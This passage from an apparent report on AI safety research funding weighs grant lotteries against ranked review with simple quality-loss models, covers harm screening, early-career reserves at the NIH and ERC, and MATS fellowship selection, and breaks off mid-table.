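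Language models could increase the number of applications further, because they make competent proposals easier to write. They became widely available in late 2022, soon after the Academy's first lottery, and might explain some of the rise. Comparing the small grants with fellowships would remove this effect only if the models helped equally with both, and they probably help more with the short form for a small grant. A lottery also rewards competent proposals more than a ranking does, because they only have to pass the screen.

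Funders can limit applications by restricting different groups of applicants. The British Academy bars anyone who holds one of its Small Research Grants from applying for another, including as a co-investigator (*Small Research Grants FAQs 2025 2026*, 2025). This leaves more money for others but doesn't limit applications from people without a grant. The FWF lets applicants who lost the draw enter the same proposal in the next call, but not those rejected before the draw. This discourages weak resubmissions without penalising anyone for bad luck, although people can still send in a new weak proposal each year.

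## What does leaving the choice to chance cost in quality?

A funder that draws lots among good proposals gives up whatever its reviewers know about which are best. How much quality it loses depends mostly on how well review scores track quality and how far down the ranking the draw reaches. A simple model gives rough estimates of both effects.

### A model of the loss

Suppose the quality of proposals follows a bell curve, and review scores have a correlation of r with quality. If r is 0, the scores carry no information, and if r is 1, they rank the proposals perfectly. When a funder supports the top fraction f by score, the average quality of the winners, in standard deviations above the average applicant, is

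r × φ(z) / f.

Here z is the cut-off score that leaves a fraction f of proposals above it, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. The winners' average score is φ(z)/f. Multiplying this by r gives their expected quality, because a proposal that scores one standard deviation above average is, on average, only r standard deviations better in quality. In a draw, every entry has the same chance, so the winners' expected quality is the average of all entries.

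The grantmaking.ai round made 33 grants from 581 applications, and a reviewer endorsed 91. The 33 applications with the best scores would be 5.7% of the total, with a z of 1.58 and an average quality of 2.01r. The top 91 would be 15.7%, with a z of 1.01 and an average quality of 1.53r. If the endorsed applications were also the top 91, drawing the 33 winners from them at random would lower average quality by 0.48r. The table repeats the calculation for other designs, with losses in standard deviations of quality.

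| Design | Winners' average quality | Loss | Loss if r = 0.3 | Loss if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 33 | 2.01r | – | – | – |
| Tie-break draw, with ten tied for the last five grants | 2.00r | 0.01r | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Bypass for the top ten, draw among the other 81 | 1.74r | 0.27r | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Draw among the top 91 | 1.53r | 0.48r | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Draw among the top 438 | 0.42r | 1.59r | 0.48 | 0.95 |
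| Draw among all 581 | 0 | 2.01r | 0.60 | 1.21 |

With r at 0.3, the average winner under ranking would be better than about 73% of applicants, compared with 68% under a draw among the top 91. That draw keeps about three-quarters of the benefit of selection at any value of r, because r multiplies both averages. A draw among the top 438 keeps only a fifth. Tie-break draws like the Swiss one barely reduce quality, but they also change very few decisions.

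The model gives similar figures for real funding rounds. In its first draw, in autumn 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation received 594 applications, approved 17 directly and entered 85 in a lottery. If it drew another 17 winners, the estimated loss in quality is about 0.20r. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Drawing those 60 from the shortlist would have reduced quality by about 0.25r, roughly half the loss in the grantmaking.ai example, because most of the shortlist was funded anyway.

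Goldberg and colleagues call this kind of loss regret, but they measure it in review scores. On that scale, the draw among 91 has a regret of 0.48 standard deviations. The loss in quality is smaller because a high score only partly reflects quality.

Nobody knows r for AI safety proposals. It can't exceed the square root of the scores' reliability, so the Norwegian averages, with reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65, could reach 0.71 to 0.81 at most. Evidence from later results suggests a much lower value. The NIH grants suggested about 0.19 across all applicants, and a review of 105 studies by Guthrie and colleagues, which Wang cites, concluded that grant peer review is at best a weak predictor of later performance. But citations are an imprecise measure of quality, which lowers these correlations. An r of 0.3 seems reasonable, and 0.6 would mean very good reviewing.

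### A test on rejected papers

Wang's study measures the loss most directly, although it uses conference papers rather than grants. It is mainly about golden tickets, which let one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject, but Wang compared every selection rule with a lottery.

Wang studied 10,625 papers that the machine learning conference ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, leaving out 2020 because reviewers that year could give only four different scores. Wang supposed that each year's conference had extra places equal to 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the number of papers it accepted. Wang filled these places with the rejected papers that had the best mean scores, then calculated how a random draw from all the rejected papers would have done. Wang measured each paper by its citation percentile among submissions from the same year, counting citations over two years.

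| Extra places, as a share of accepted papers | Advantage of mean score over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.7 | 2.7 to 16.0 |
| 2% | 8.3 | 3.9 to 14.1 |
| 5% | 7.0 | 3.7 to 10.0 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |

Ranking beat the lottery at every size, and its advantage was larger when there were fewer places to fill. With 10% extra places and citations counted over three years, the advantage was 11.1 points (7.9 to 14.1). The three-year figures stop at 2022, and Wang's two-year figures for the same period give an advantage of about 10.8 points. Almost all the difference between the three-year and full two-year results therefore comes from leaving out 2023 and 2024, rather than from counting citations for longer.

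#### Missing papers

Wang could not find citation records for 30.2% of the rejected papers. Coverage was at least 96% in every year up to 2021 but only 55–61% from 2022 to 2024, so the later results are less reliable. A missing record doesn't mean a paper went unpublished. Wang searched for 150 of the papers without a verified match and found eight. Another 107 had a possible match that Wang could not confirm, and 35 had none.

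Wang recalculated ranking's advantage at 10% extra places under three assumptions about the missing papers. It was 9.9 points if they all had the lowest percentile, 7.9 if they had no citations, and 5.1 if they matched the average for rejected papers. None of these assumptions covers the worst case for ranking, in which the missing papers include many successful ones that reviewers had given low scores.

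#### Why this overstates the cost of a funder's lottery

Wang's lottery draws from every rejected paper, including those that all the reviewers disliked, but funders screen applications first. Fang and Casadevall suggest that a funder that can support 10% of applications should draw from the top 20 to 30%.

The model gives a rough estimate of the loss from a narrower draw. At 10% extra places, Wang's ranking selected 686 papers. Drawing that number at random from the 1,372 best-scoring papers, twice as many, would have lost about 1.1 percentile points compared with ranking. Drawing from three times as many would have lost about 1.8 points, still far below 6.6. These estimates assume that expected citations rise in a straight line with scores.

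The study also leaves out accepted papers, so it can't measure how much quality is lost when the strongest submissions have to enter the lottery. A funder that doesn't let those submissions skip the lottery would lose that quality as well. Among the rejected papers, the 6.6-point advantage corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.13. The correlation across all submissions would probably be higher, because leaving out accepted papers restricts the range.

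### When a few projects produce most of the value

A bell curve has few extreme values, so it leaves out the outliers that may produce most of the value of research.

The model can allow for this if the logarithm of a project's value, instead of the value itself, follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The larger s is, the more of the total value comes from the best projects. The winners' average value, as a multiple of the average applicant's, is then Φ(s × r − z) / f, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The table shows how much value a draw among the top 91 would lose, as a share of the value of funding the top 33.

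| Share of all value that the best tenth of projects would produce | Loss if r = 0.3 | Loss if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.5% | 7% |
| 39% | 13% | 24% |
| 76% | 24% | 41% |

A lottery sacrifices more quality when reviewers are better, and the loss grows further when projects differ widely in quality. With r at 0.6, a project three standard deviations above average in quality would be funded 61% of the time by ranking and 30% of the time by the draw. It would be more likely to reach the draw than to finish in the top 33, but would then usually lose. With r at 0.3, its chances would be 24% under ranking and 16% under the draw.

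These figures are based on the assumption that reviewers recognise exceptional projects as well as they recognise ordinary differences. If reviewers mark down unusual ideas, and the exceptional projects are mostly unusual, the loss from a draw would be smaller, and a draw might even do better than ranking. Wang's study can't settle this because it measures success in percentiles, and a paper with 5,000 citations may rank only slightly above one with 500. Wang also warns that the average result doesn't establish what happens among the rarest successes.

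A funder could also avoid choosing among projects by giving them all smaller grants. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) argues that funding as many researchers as possible makes major discoveries more likely. The grantmaking.ai round could have given each of the 91 endorsed projects about $11,000 instead of giving 33 of them nearly three times as much. A grant that size would suit someone who needs a little computing time but not six months' salary.

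### Why citations are a poor measure of safety value

Citation counts may not measure scientific quality well. *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences* (2023) shows that chance alone can produce very unequal citation counts, and concludes that they can't indicate a publication's quality. That conclusion goes too far, because a pattern that chance could produce may still have other causes. Reviewers' scores predicted citations in Wang's data, which would not happen if citations were pure luck. Either quality or fashions shared by reviewers and citing researchers could explain that result.

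The larger problem for AI safety is that citations only record attention from other authors, while the aim is to prevent harm. A test that leads a company to delay a dangerous model might never appear in a journal. Citations also favor larger research agendas. Agent foundations produces very few papers, so far fewer people could cite a result there than an equally useful one in interpretability. A funder that judged its lottery by citations would tend to conclude that it should have backed the most popular agendas.

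Citation counts also don't subtract for harm. By that measure, a paper that made AI systems more dangerous could be cited thousands of times and count as one of the funder's best decisions.

### The effort a lottery could save

Writing proposals takes time away from research, so a lottery that reduced the time spent applying could benefit science even if it chose slightly worse projects. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, work out when this would happen.

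In Gross and Bergstrom's model, each researcher has an idea of a certain value and decides how much work to put into the proposal. Strong proposals take more work, but good ideas are easier to write up well, so the funder can learn something about an idea from its proposal. Researchers weigh the work against their chance of winning, and they may also want a grant for private reasons, such as promotion. Gross and Bergstrom find the point at which nobody would gain by writing a stronger or weaker proposal. They then take the value of the winning projects and subtract the value of the research that applicants gave up to write proposals.

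When a funder can support fewer proposals, researchers with good ideas have to work harder to stay ahead. The winning projects get better, but past some point the wasted effort grows faster than their quality does. In the extreme case, where reviewers are perfect and a great many applicants compete for one grant, the wasted effort cancels out the grant's entire value.

A lottery leads researchers to put less effort into their proposals, because a strong proposal earns only a chance of a grant. Suppose 45% of proposals qualify and a third of those win. Qualifying is then worth a third as much as a certain grant, so researchers put in a third as much effort. There are also a third as many grants, so the net benefit per grant is the same as if the funder could afford to support all 45%. The table applies Gross and Bergstrom's formulas to their illustrative numbers, assuming perfect reviewers.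 The best possible idea has a value of 1, and the worst has a value of 0.25.

| Per grant | Fund the top 15% | Draw among the top 45%, fund a third of them |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of funded projects | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Research lost to writing proposals | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Net benefit | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Net benefit if a grant also brings a private reward of 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.09 |

The lottery funds projects that are 18% less valuable on average, but it leaves science better off overall. With private rewards, the ranked competition causes more research to be lost than it funds. Gross and Bergstrom also consider lotteries with several tiers, in which better proposals get better odds. In their numerical examples, these fall between the lottery and the ranked competition on both value and waste.

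None of these numbers comes from data. Assuming perfect reviewers also exaggerates the waste, because applicants have less reason to polish a proposal if reviewers can't recognise the improvement. The model assumes that a lottery attracts the same ideas as a ranking, and it leaves out the cost of reviewing and the time applicants save by revising a rejected proposal for another competition.

#### Whether applicants really write less

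Liu and colleagues surveyed New Zealand applicants, and only 16% said the lottery led them to spend less time on their application, while 5% said it led them to spend more. This is a weak test of the model, which would predict only a modest reduction in effort because passing the screen was much harder than winning the draw. Between 2013 and 2019, 86 of 394 applications passed the screen, and 56 of those 86 won the draw.

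Other evidence also suggests that competition, rather than paperwork, drives the effort researchers put into applications. Gross and Bergstrom cite an Australian funder that halved the length of its application form in 2014, after which researchers spent more time on their proposals.

Holding the draw before anyone writes a full proposal saves effort more reliably. In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025), Luebber, Krach and colleagues studied a German programme for innovation in university teaching. In 2024 the programme received 6,033 expressions of interest, chose 500 applicants by lottery and invited them to write full proposals. It received 461 proposals and funded 152 after peer review. Applicants and their collaborators reported spending about 11 hours on an expression of interest and 72 on a full proposal. Luebber and colleagues estimate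 that the whole process cost €4.19 million in staff time, compared with €13.13 million for ordinary peer review. The second figure is hypothetical and depends on how confident applicants said they were that they would have written a full proposal anyway.

The loss in quality is also larger, because reviewers never see most ideas. If all 5,792 eligible applicants had written full proposals, the winners chosen by ranking would have had an average quality of 2.32r. Ranking only the 461 gives 1.10r. The loss of 1.22r is two and a half times the loss from the draw among 91, although it would be smaller if some applicants had dropped out. Reviewers reported that the proposals were about as good as they had expected, but they could not compare them with the proposals that the other applicants would have written.

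A draw can save less effort when an AI safety funder uses a short application form. If each grantmaking.ai application took a day, applicants together spent about 18 days for every grant awarded. That time is worth reducing, but a draw held after the reviews would probably save only part of it. The time saved would also be the applicants', so the funder couldn't use it to pay for more grants.

### Screening for harm

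A draw doesn't screen out harmful projects. An AI safety project might publish a method that helps attackers, or a flawed test that gives a company false confidence in a dangerous model. The Volkswagen Foundation acknowledges that "the lot is blind to quality" and says that the process needs quality assurance first. Checking for harm before the draw is even more important, because a weak project only wastes its grant, while a harmful one can do damage worth many times the money.

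Suppose that three of the 91 endorsed projects would do serious damage and no reviewer noticed. A draw for 33 grants would fund at least one of them 75% of the time. A ranking might do no better if the dangerous projects looked impressive, but a panel that discusses the finalists has another opportunity to spot the problem. A funder that uses a lottery should therefore screen projects for downside risk before the draw, and keep that screen separate from the merit score so that a brilliant proposal can't earn enough points to outweigh its danger.

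Someone also has to decide how many objections should exclude a project. Suppose three reviewers each recognise 60% of harmful projects and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If one objection is enough, they will stop 94% of the harmful projects and 14% of the safe ones. Requiring two objections reduces the false alarms to under 1%, but stops only 65% of the harmful projects. Reviewers with similar training would probably miss the same dangers, so the detection rates could be lower. They might also flag unfamiliar agendas more often, which would undo some of the variety that the lottery was meant to add.

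Even careful reviewers can't see everything in a proposal. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI developer Thinking Machines, points out that the skills a model uses to find and patch security flaws can also help attackers exploit them. The company suspects that some skills favour defenders, and it invites grant applicants to test whether training can strengthen only those skills. Reviewers screening such proposals would have to judge whether the work would help defenders more than attackers before anyone has done the research.

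Plans also change after a project is funded. One company in *Introducing 11 new AI safety organizations* was building tools to speed up safety research. It planned to keep some private, partly because of dual-use risks, and later to "repurpose" its infrastructure for other high-stakes research. That may be sensible, but a reviewer who approves the safety tools has not assessed the later use. Anonymous review, which lottery applicants like, makes that risk harder to judge because reviewers can't see whether a team has handled dangerous results responsibly before.

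A second check after the draw would catch some of what the first one missed. The funder would have only 33 winners to examine, would know their names, and could draw a replacement for any project it excluded. It would have to publish the grounds for exclusion beforehand and limit them to harm, or the panel could use the check to throw out winners it never liked. For projects whose danger depends on what they find, the funder could pay in stages and require a review before the team releases its results.

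## Do reserves for early-career researchers bring in new ideas?

Unlike lotteries, reserves deliberately favour one group. Most go to early-career researchers, partly to keep them in science and partly in the hope that they have newer ideas than senior researchers. There is fairly good evidence that an early grant affects who keeps competing for funding, but nobody seems to have measured whether reserving money for early-career researchers changes what a field studies.

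### Three designs and two funding lines

Funders favour early-career applicants in three main ways. Some reserve a fixed budget for them and let the score needed for funding vary. Others accept scores from them that are weaker by a set amount, so the number of winners varies. A third group runs a separate competition with an eligibility window, which also changes whom reviewers compare these applicants with and often the criteria.

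Suppose 70 established and 30 early-career researchers apply for 20 grants, and a panel scores each application out of 100. The funder first uses the same cutoff score for everyone, then tries reserving eight grants for the early-career group.

| | One line for everyone | Eight grants reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Early-career winners | 4 of 30 (13%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Early-career funding line | 77 | 69 |
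| Established winners | 16 of 70 (23%) | 12 of 70 (17%) |
| Established funding line | 77 | 81 |

The reserve holds eight grants but adds only four early-career winners, because the other four would have won anyway. If the four established researchers who lose out scored 80, 79, 78 and 77, and their replacements scored 75, 73, 71 and 69, the winners' average score falls by 1.3 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.3 with quality, the winners' average quality falls by about 0.04 standard deviations. That is less than a third of the estimated loss from drawing lots among the 91 endorsed applications in the grantmaking.ai round.

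The reserve would produce a gain instead of a loss if reviewers underrate early-career applicants by more than 6.5 points, perhaps because these applicants have shorter publication lists. The four newcomers would then be better on average than the people they displace.

A 12-point allowance for early-career applicants would have produced the same winners as the reserve. But if twice as many equally good early-career researchers applied the next year, the allowance would fund more of them and fewer established researchers, while the reserve would still fund eight. A reserve can even reduce the number of early-career researchers funded if they can't enter the general competition and more than eight of them would have won there.

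### The NIH's early-stage investigators

The NIH gives priority to "early-stage investigators", who finished their final degree or clinical training within the past ten years and haven't yet won a substantial NIH grant. Several of its institutes used to publish a more generous payline (the score needed for funding) for them. But *Implementing a Unified NIH Funding Strategy* (NIH, 2025) announced that from January 2026 institutes would no longer rely on paylines, which about half of them had used. Institute directors now weigh the whole peer review along with other factors, including career stage and geography. Early-career applicants may therefore still be favored, but they can't look up the score they need.

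It is unclear how much this will change decisions. The acting director of one NIH centre wrote on NIH's funding blog (2026) that its strategy "remains fundamentally unchanged".

The table uses figures from *NIH Support for Early Stage Investigators* (NIH, 2026) for R01-equivalent grants, the agency's standard awards for independent research projects. The first three columns of numbers show the percentage of applicants who won a grant.

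| Career stage | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change in number of winners, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 29.8% | 26.1% | 18.9% | −20% |
| New to the NIH, but past the ten-year limit | 18.0% | 15.8% | 10.0% | −33% |
| About to lose all NIH funding | 27.0% | 23.9% | 16.9% | −23% |
| Established, with other NIH funding | 31.9% | 27.3% | 19.6% | −23% |

Everyone's chances of winning an NIH grant fell in 2025, probably in part because the NIH began paying for more grants in full upfront, which left less money for other awards that year. Early-stage researchers' chances fell slightly less than those of other applicants. Panels discussed a smaller share of early-stage researchers' applications than of established researchers' (62% against 69%), but the NIH funded a slightly larger share of those discussed (30% against 28%). A modest preference for early-stage researchers at the final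 stage could explain this pattern, but so could differences between the applications.

People who are new to the NIH but past the ten-year limit do much worse than early-stage applicants. In 2025 their success rate was about half as high, and their number of awards fell the most. Losing the agency's priority can't explain the whole gap, because only 52% of them got as far as having an application discussed. People who still haven't won a grant after ten years may also differ from those who won sooner. But this group's average age is 50, and it presumably includes people who come to biomedical research from other fields or from industry. An early-career reserve doesn't help them.

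In October 2026 the NIH (2026) announced that it had funded 1,648 early-stage investigators in the fiscal year, the most ever. That is 44% more than in 2025, but only 2% more than the 1,609 it funded in 2022. The announcement does not give the share of early-stage applicants who won funding in 2026.

Some of the additional awards might otherwise have gone to other researchers. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the AAMC, the association that represents American medical schools, counts 15,680 new and competing NIH grants in 2026, 2% fewer than in 2024, while the number of early-stage winners rose by 16%. The comparison is rough because the AAMC's total covers many kinds of grant, but when the total is flat, more awards for one group mean fewer for others.

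In December 2017 the NIH shifted its priority from young researchers to laboratories about to run out of money, according to The Scientist's *NIH Revises Funding Strategy for Young Researchers*. Its principal deputy director said, "Age should not matter." Earlier that year the NIH had proposed limiting how many grants one person could hold, and senior scientists objected. In 2026 it asked for comments on a similar cap. A cap would free money for newcomers of any age by taking it from the best-funded laboratories rather than from mid-career researchers with a single grant.

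### The European Research Council's Starting Grants

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, has a separate budget and competition for early-career researchers. For 2026, it earmarked €705 million for these Starting Grants, or about €1.7 million per project. According to the University of Cambridge's *ERC Starting Grant*, applicants must show potential for independence, for example through publications without their doctoral supervisor, and can win only one Starting Grant in their career.

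The earmark spares early-career researchers from competing with senior ones, but they still compete with each other. The ERC received 4,807 proposals in its 2026 Starting Grant call and selected 421, a success rate of 8.8% (ERC, 2026). The rate was 12.2% in the previous call, according to EU-Büro's *Results of the ERC Starting Grant Call 2026*. Applications had risen by 22.4%, which implies that the ERC made about 480 awards the year before. If it had made that many again, the rate would have been about 10%. So roughly two-thirds of the fall in the success rate came from extra applications and a third from fewer grants.

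From 2027 the ERC will let more people in. Innovayt's *ERC 2027 Work Programme*, a consultancy's guide for applicants, sets out the changes:

| Grant | Years since doctorate, old rule | Years since doctorate, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | 2 to 7 | 0 to 10 |
| Consolidator, the next grant up | 7 to 12 | 5 to 15 |

Under the old rule, someone who reached seven years without a Starting Grant immediately had to compete with people up to five years ahead of them. The new windows overlap by five years, which makes this transition much less abrupt. But the Starting Grant window has also doubled, and if the budget doesn't grow to match, more people will compete for each grant.

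The wider window also makes people who have just finished a doctorate compete with people who have ten years' experience. The ERC told applicants to its 2026 calls that success rates were similar across the window and that panels allow for career stage when they read a CV. Allowing for career stage may be harder when the gap between applicants is ten years instead of five.

### What an early grant changes

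The Netherlands awards personal grants at three career stages: Veni for recent PhDs, Vidi for mid-career researchers and Vici for senior ones. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares applicants just above Veni's strict cut-off score with those just below it. The two groups' scores were nearly identical, so chance largely decided who won.

| Later result | Just missed a Veni | Just won a Veni |
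|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later research grants than the narrow losers, not counting the €250,000 Veni itself. Bol and colleagues call this funding gap a Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. But at the funding cutoff they found no jump in publications, citations or h-index, a measure that combines the two.

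Part of the gap arises because losers stop applying. Among those who did apply for a mid-career grant, about 25% of the narrow losers won one, compared with 44% of the narrow winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners but kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won, closing roughly a third of the gap. The losers applied less often by choice, as they had mostly stayed in academia and had not moved abroad. Winners who applied may have succeeded more often because the earlier grant impressed reviewers, or because the money gave them time to write a better proposal.

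#### Did losing make people better?

Narrowly missing a grant early in a career seems to lead to more highly cited work later. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists whose NIH grant applications fell just below the funding line with those whose applications fell just above it. A near miss raised the chance of publishing a highly cited paper in the next ten years by 6.1% and the average citations per paper by 34%, though both results were only just statistically significant (p = 0.041 and 0.046). A near miss was also associated with a more than 10% chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system.

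If the people who disappear are mostly the weaker ones, those who remain will look better even if failure taught them nothing. Wang, Jones and Wang tried to correct for this by removing the least successful narrow winners until both groups had lost the same share of people. This helps but may not remove all of the bias, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 narrow losers. Half of each group are strong researchers whose papers average 40 citations, and the other half's papers average 20. Winning or losing has no effect on anyone's work.

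| | Strong researchers who stay | Others who stay | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| Losers | 40 | 10 | 36 |
| Winners, after removing the 20 least cited | 35 | 15 | 34 |

The losers appear to do 20% better than the winners, and the correction reduces but doesn't eliminate the difference. Winners here leave for reasons unrelated to their ability, while losers mostly leave when their work is going badly. Dropping the weakest winners from the comparison can't make up for the strong winners who left.

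A later replication, covering 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and Canada, suggests that this happens in practice. Among people who applied again, narrow losers had better-cited papers than narrow winners, but the difference vanished when the researchers included people who never reapplied. The replication also found a much weaker Matthew effect than in the Netherlands. 20% of narrow winners won a later grant from the same funder, compared with 18% of narrow losers. Earlier funding didn't improve people's review scores, so most of the advantage seems to come from winners applying more often.

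Rejection therefore probably doesn't make researchers better. An early grant doesn't make them noticeably more productive, but it does keep them competing. A reserve gives more newcomers that encouragement, and in a small field it could affect who leads research groups a decade later. A funder could get some of the same benefit for almost nothing by telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which Bol and colleagues suggest so that good researchers don't conclude another attempt is hopeless.

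None of these studies recorded what people researched, so they don't show whether the newcomers a funder keeps will pursue new ideas or old ones.

### Whether younger researchers have newer ideas

The NIH explicitly hopes that reserving funds for early-career researchers will bring in new ideas. *Understanding NIH's Unified Funding Strategy* presents a graph as evidence that "scientists often have their most innovative ideas early in their careers".

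The best-known study of the question is *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (2019), by the economists Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya, who now directs the NIH. They searched the text of nearly all biomedical papers since 1946 for terms that had only recently entered the literature. Papers by younger researchers were more likely to use these terms. The papers most likely to use them had a young first author (usually the person who did most of the work) and an experienced last author (usually the head of the laboratory).

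This supports funding young researchers, but not necessarily to work alone. The ERC treats publications written without a supervisor as a sign of independence, whereas the most up-to-date papers in Packalen and Bhattacharya's data came from partnerships between junior and senior researchers.

Their measure also counts an idea as new if the term for it is recent, however many people already use it. In AI safety, a newcomer who applied the latest interpretability technique would score higher than one who took up an old problem in agent foundations. Young researchers could therefore use newer ideas than older researchers and still concentrate a field on fewer topics.

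Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin offer stronger evidence about newcomers in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They studied areas of the life sciences in which 452 eminent researchers had died prematurely. After the deaths, the researchers' collaborators published less in those areas, while outsiders who had not worked with them published more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Since the timing of an early death has little to do with the state of a field, the deaths probably caused these changes.

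Outsiders with good ideas had apparently stayed away while the star was alive, which is a reason to doubt that money alone will bring them in, particularly if the leading researchers in an area also review the proposals. These outsiders were new to the area but not necessarily young. A reserve that counts years since a doctorate would exclude an experienced economist or security engineer who wanted to move into AI safety, but admit a recent graduate of one of the field's best-known groups. A funder looking for different ideas would do better to define a newcomer as someone who hasn't worked in the field before, even though that is harder to check than the date of a doctorate.

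### Asking for a new direction

The NIH designed its Katz award for early-career researchers who want to leave the line of work they trained in. It is a newcomer track, open only to early-stage investigators, and it requires them to propose something different from what they have done before. The rules in NIH's *Stephen I. Katz Early Stage Investigator Research Project Grant* are unusually strict:

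- The applicant must explain on one page how the project departs from their earlier research.
- The project can use their existing expertise but can't be an extension of earlier work.
- The application must not contain preliminary data, meaning any data not yet published. The NIH withdraws applications that do.
- Reviewers judge whether the project is feasible from its reasoning and from published evidence.
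- The grant can last up to five years, and there is no fixed limit on its budget.

The NIH created the Katz award in 2020, and the current call runs until August 2028. Reviewers assess Katz applications as a group, separately from the general pool, according to RIT's *NIH opportunity for early stage investigators looking to explore new research directions*. This should help because every Katz applicant is changing direction, and NIH panels appear to penalise people who do so when they renew a grant.

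The ban on preliminary data removes an advantage of well-equipped laboratories, but it deprives reviewers of some of the best evidence that a project will work, so their scores may predict results less well. It also makes it hard for applicants who have already tested their idea to use their findings, because including unpublished results disqualifies the application, while publishing them first suggests to the NIH that the direction is no longer new.

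There doesn't seem to be a published evaluation of the Katz award. Times Higher Education's *More early career scientists winning NIH funding* reports that NIH leaders partly credited it for an earlier rise in early-career grants, but this shows at most that more early-career researchers won money. An evaluation would have to check whether Katz winners stayed with their new subjects and whether few others were studying those subjects.

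The second check matters because the rules define a new direction by comparison with the applicant's own past. The NIH does ask applicants to explain separately what is innovative about the project, and warns that a change of direction isn't innovative in itself. But an AI safety funder that copied only the central rule would treat a researcher who left agent foundations for interpretability the same as one who moved the other way. The first would join a large agenda, while the second would join agent foundations, where the 2025 headcount found eight people. To widen the field, the funder would also have to ask how many people already work on the applicant's new subject.

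## Do fellowships widen the field or reproduce existing agendas?

Fellowships bring many new people into AI safety research, but most fellows start on a topic that an established researcher proposed or approved. Whether a fellowship widens the field therefore depends largely on who its mentors are. MATS, one of the biggest programmes, chooses some of its mentors for variety. Evidence about what fellows would have done without a fellowship is much weaker, and there is hardly any about whether they later move away from their mentors' agendas.

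### The route into the field

People often begin with an introductory course or a technical boot camp, then do a part-time research project, a full-time fellowship and finally a job. Nobody has to take every step, but each one makes the next easier. MATS advises applicants to gain experience in research programmes such as SPAR and boot camps such as ARENA, and reports an acceptance rate of about 4–7%.

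SPAR is a part-time, remote program that pairs newcomers with a mentor. It accepted about 300 people in one 2025 round, roughly three times as many as MATS, and paid no stipend. MATS is full-time, lasts 10 to 12 weeks and takes place mainly in Berkeley and London. Its summer 2026 cohort was its largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Those fellows received $15,000 for the summer, and MATS is offering $19,200 for summer 2027, along with housing, meals and a separate computing budget. About three-quarters of fellows stay for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

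AI companies also run fellowships. The Anthropic Fellows Program shares some applicants with MATS, whose selection data include people being considered for both.

BlueDot Impact's career transition grants pay people to move into AI safety or biosecurity without attaching them to a mentor. They generally start at $20,000 and can reach $200,000. Manifund reports that the application takes about 45 minutes and that decisions take 12 days on average. Coefficient Giving ran a similar programme until September 2026, when it handed the work to BlueDot. By 1 November, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200, so most must have come from its programme of smaller, faster grants.

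A fellowship doesn't guarantee a job afterwards. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that "hyper-selective hiring" was keeping promising people out.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed account of a fellowship's selection is *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned website dated 10 May 2026. It seems to use MATS's internal records, but some of its conclusions contradict its own tables, so MATS's public statements are safer to rely on where they exist. The site's total of 126 offers is consistent with the 120 fellows MATS reports.

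One of the site's pages, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, describes the process:

1. MATS received 2,203 applications, and a language model screened out 212 that clearly fell short.
2. Language models scored the rest against written criteria, and 804 went on to mentors.
3. Mentors invited 519 of these people to an interview or a work test.
4. Mentors ranked 189 as people they would like to work with.
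5. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

Almost two-thirds of applicants were therefore out before any mentor reviewed them. For the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, the score was

0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

Technical execution was itself 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Applicants applied to streams, which are groups of fellows and mentors who share a research agenda. Relevance was 1.0 if an applicant's experience directly matched those streams, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if distant.

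Suppose two applicants each score 8 out of 10 for research skills and 6 for everything else. The one with directly relevant experience gets a total of 7.0, and the one with distant experience gets 5.4. Even a 10 for technical execution would raise the second applicant's total only to 6.8, so the discount for distant experience can outweigh a large advantage in engineering.

The discount depends on how well applicants match the streams they want to join, so it doesn't automatically favour popular agendas. Someone who has worked on an obscure problem gets full credit if a stream covers it. But applicants whose subject no mentor covers lose marks in every stream. Such applicants may be the most likely to bring in a new agenda.

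MATS chose the weights by judgement. *Are the composite weights right?* tests them on 480 applicants who had reached mentors, and finds that other discounts would have predicted the mentors' choices hardly any better. This suggests that the formula weighs relevant experience much as mentors do, but the test uses no data from after selection, so it can't show that people with relevant experience do better research.

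#### Offers by track

Applicants could choose several tracks, so the rows below overlap. The offers add up to 186, although only 126 people received one.

| Track chosen | Applied | Reached mentors | Ranked by a mentor | Offers | Offers per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
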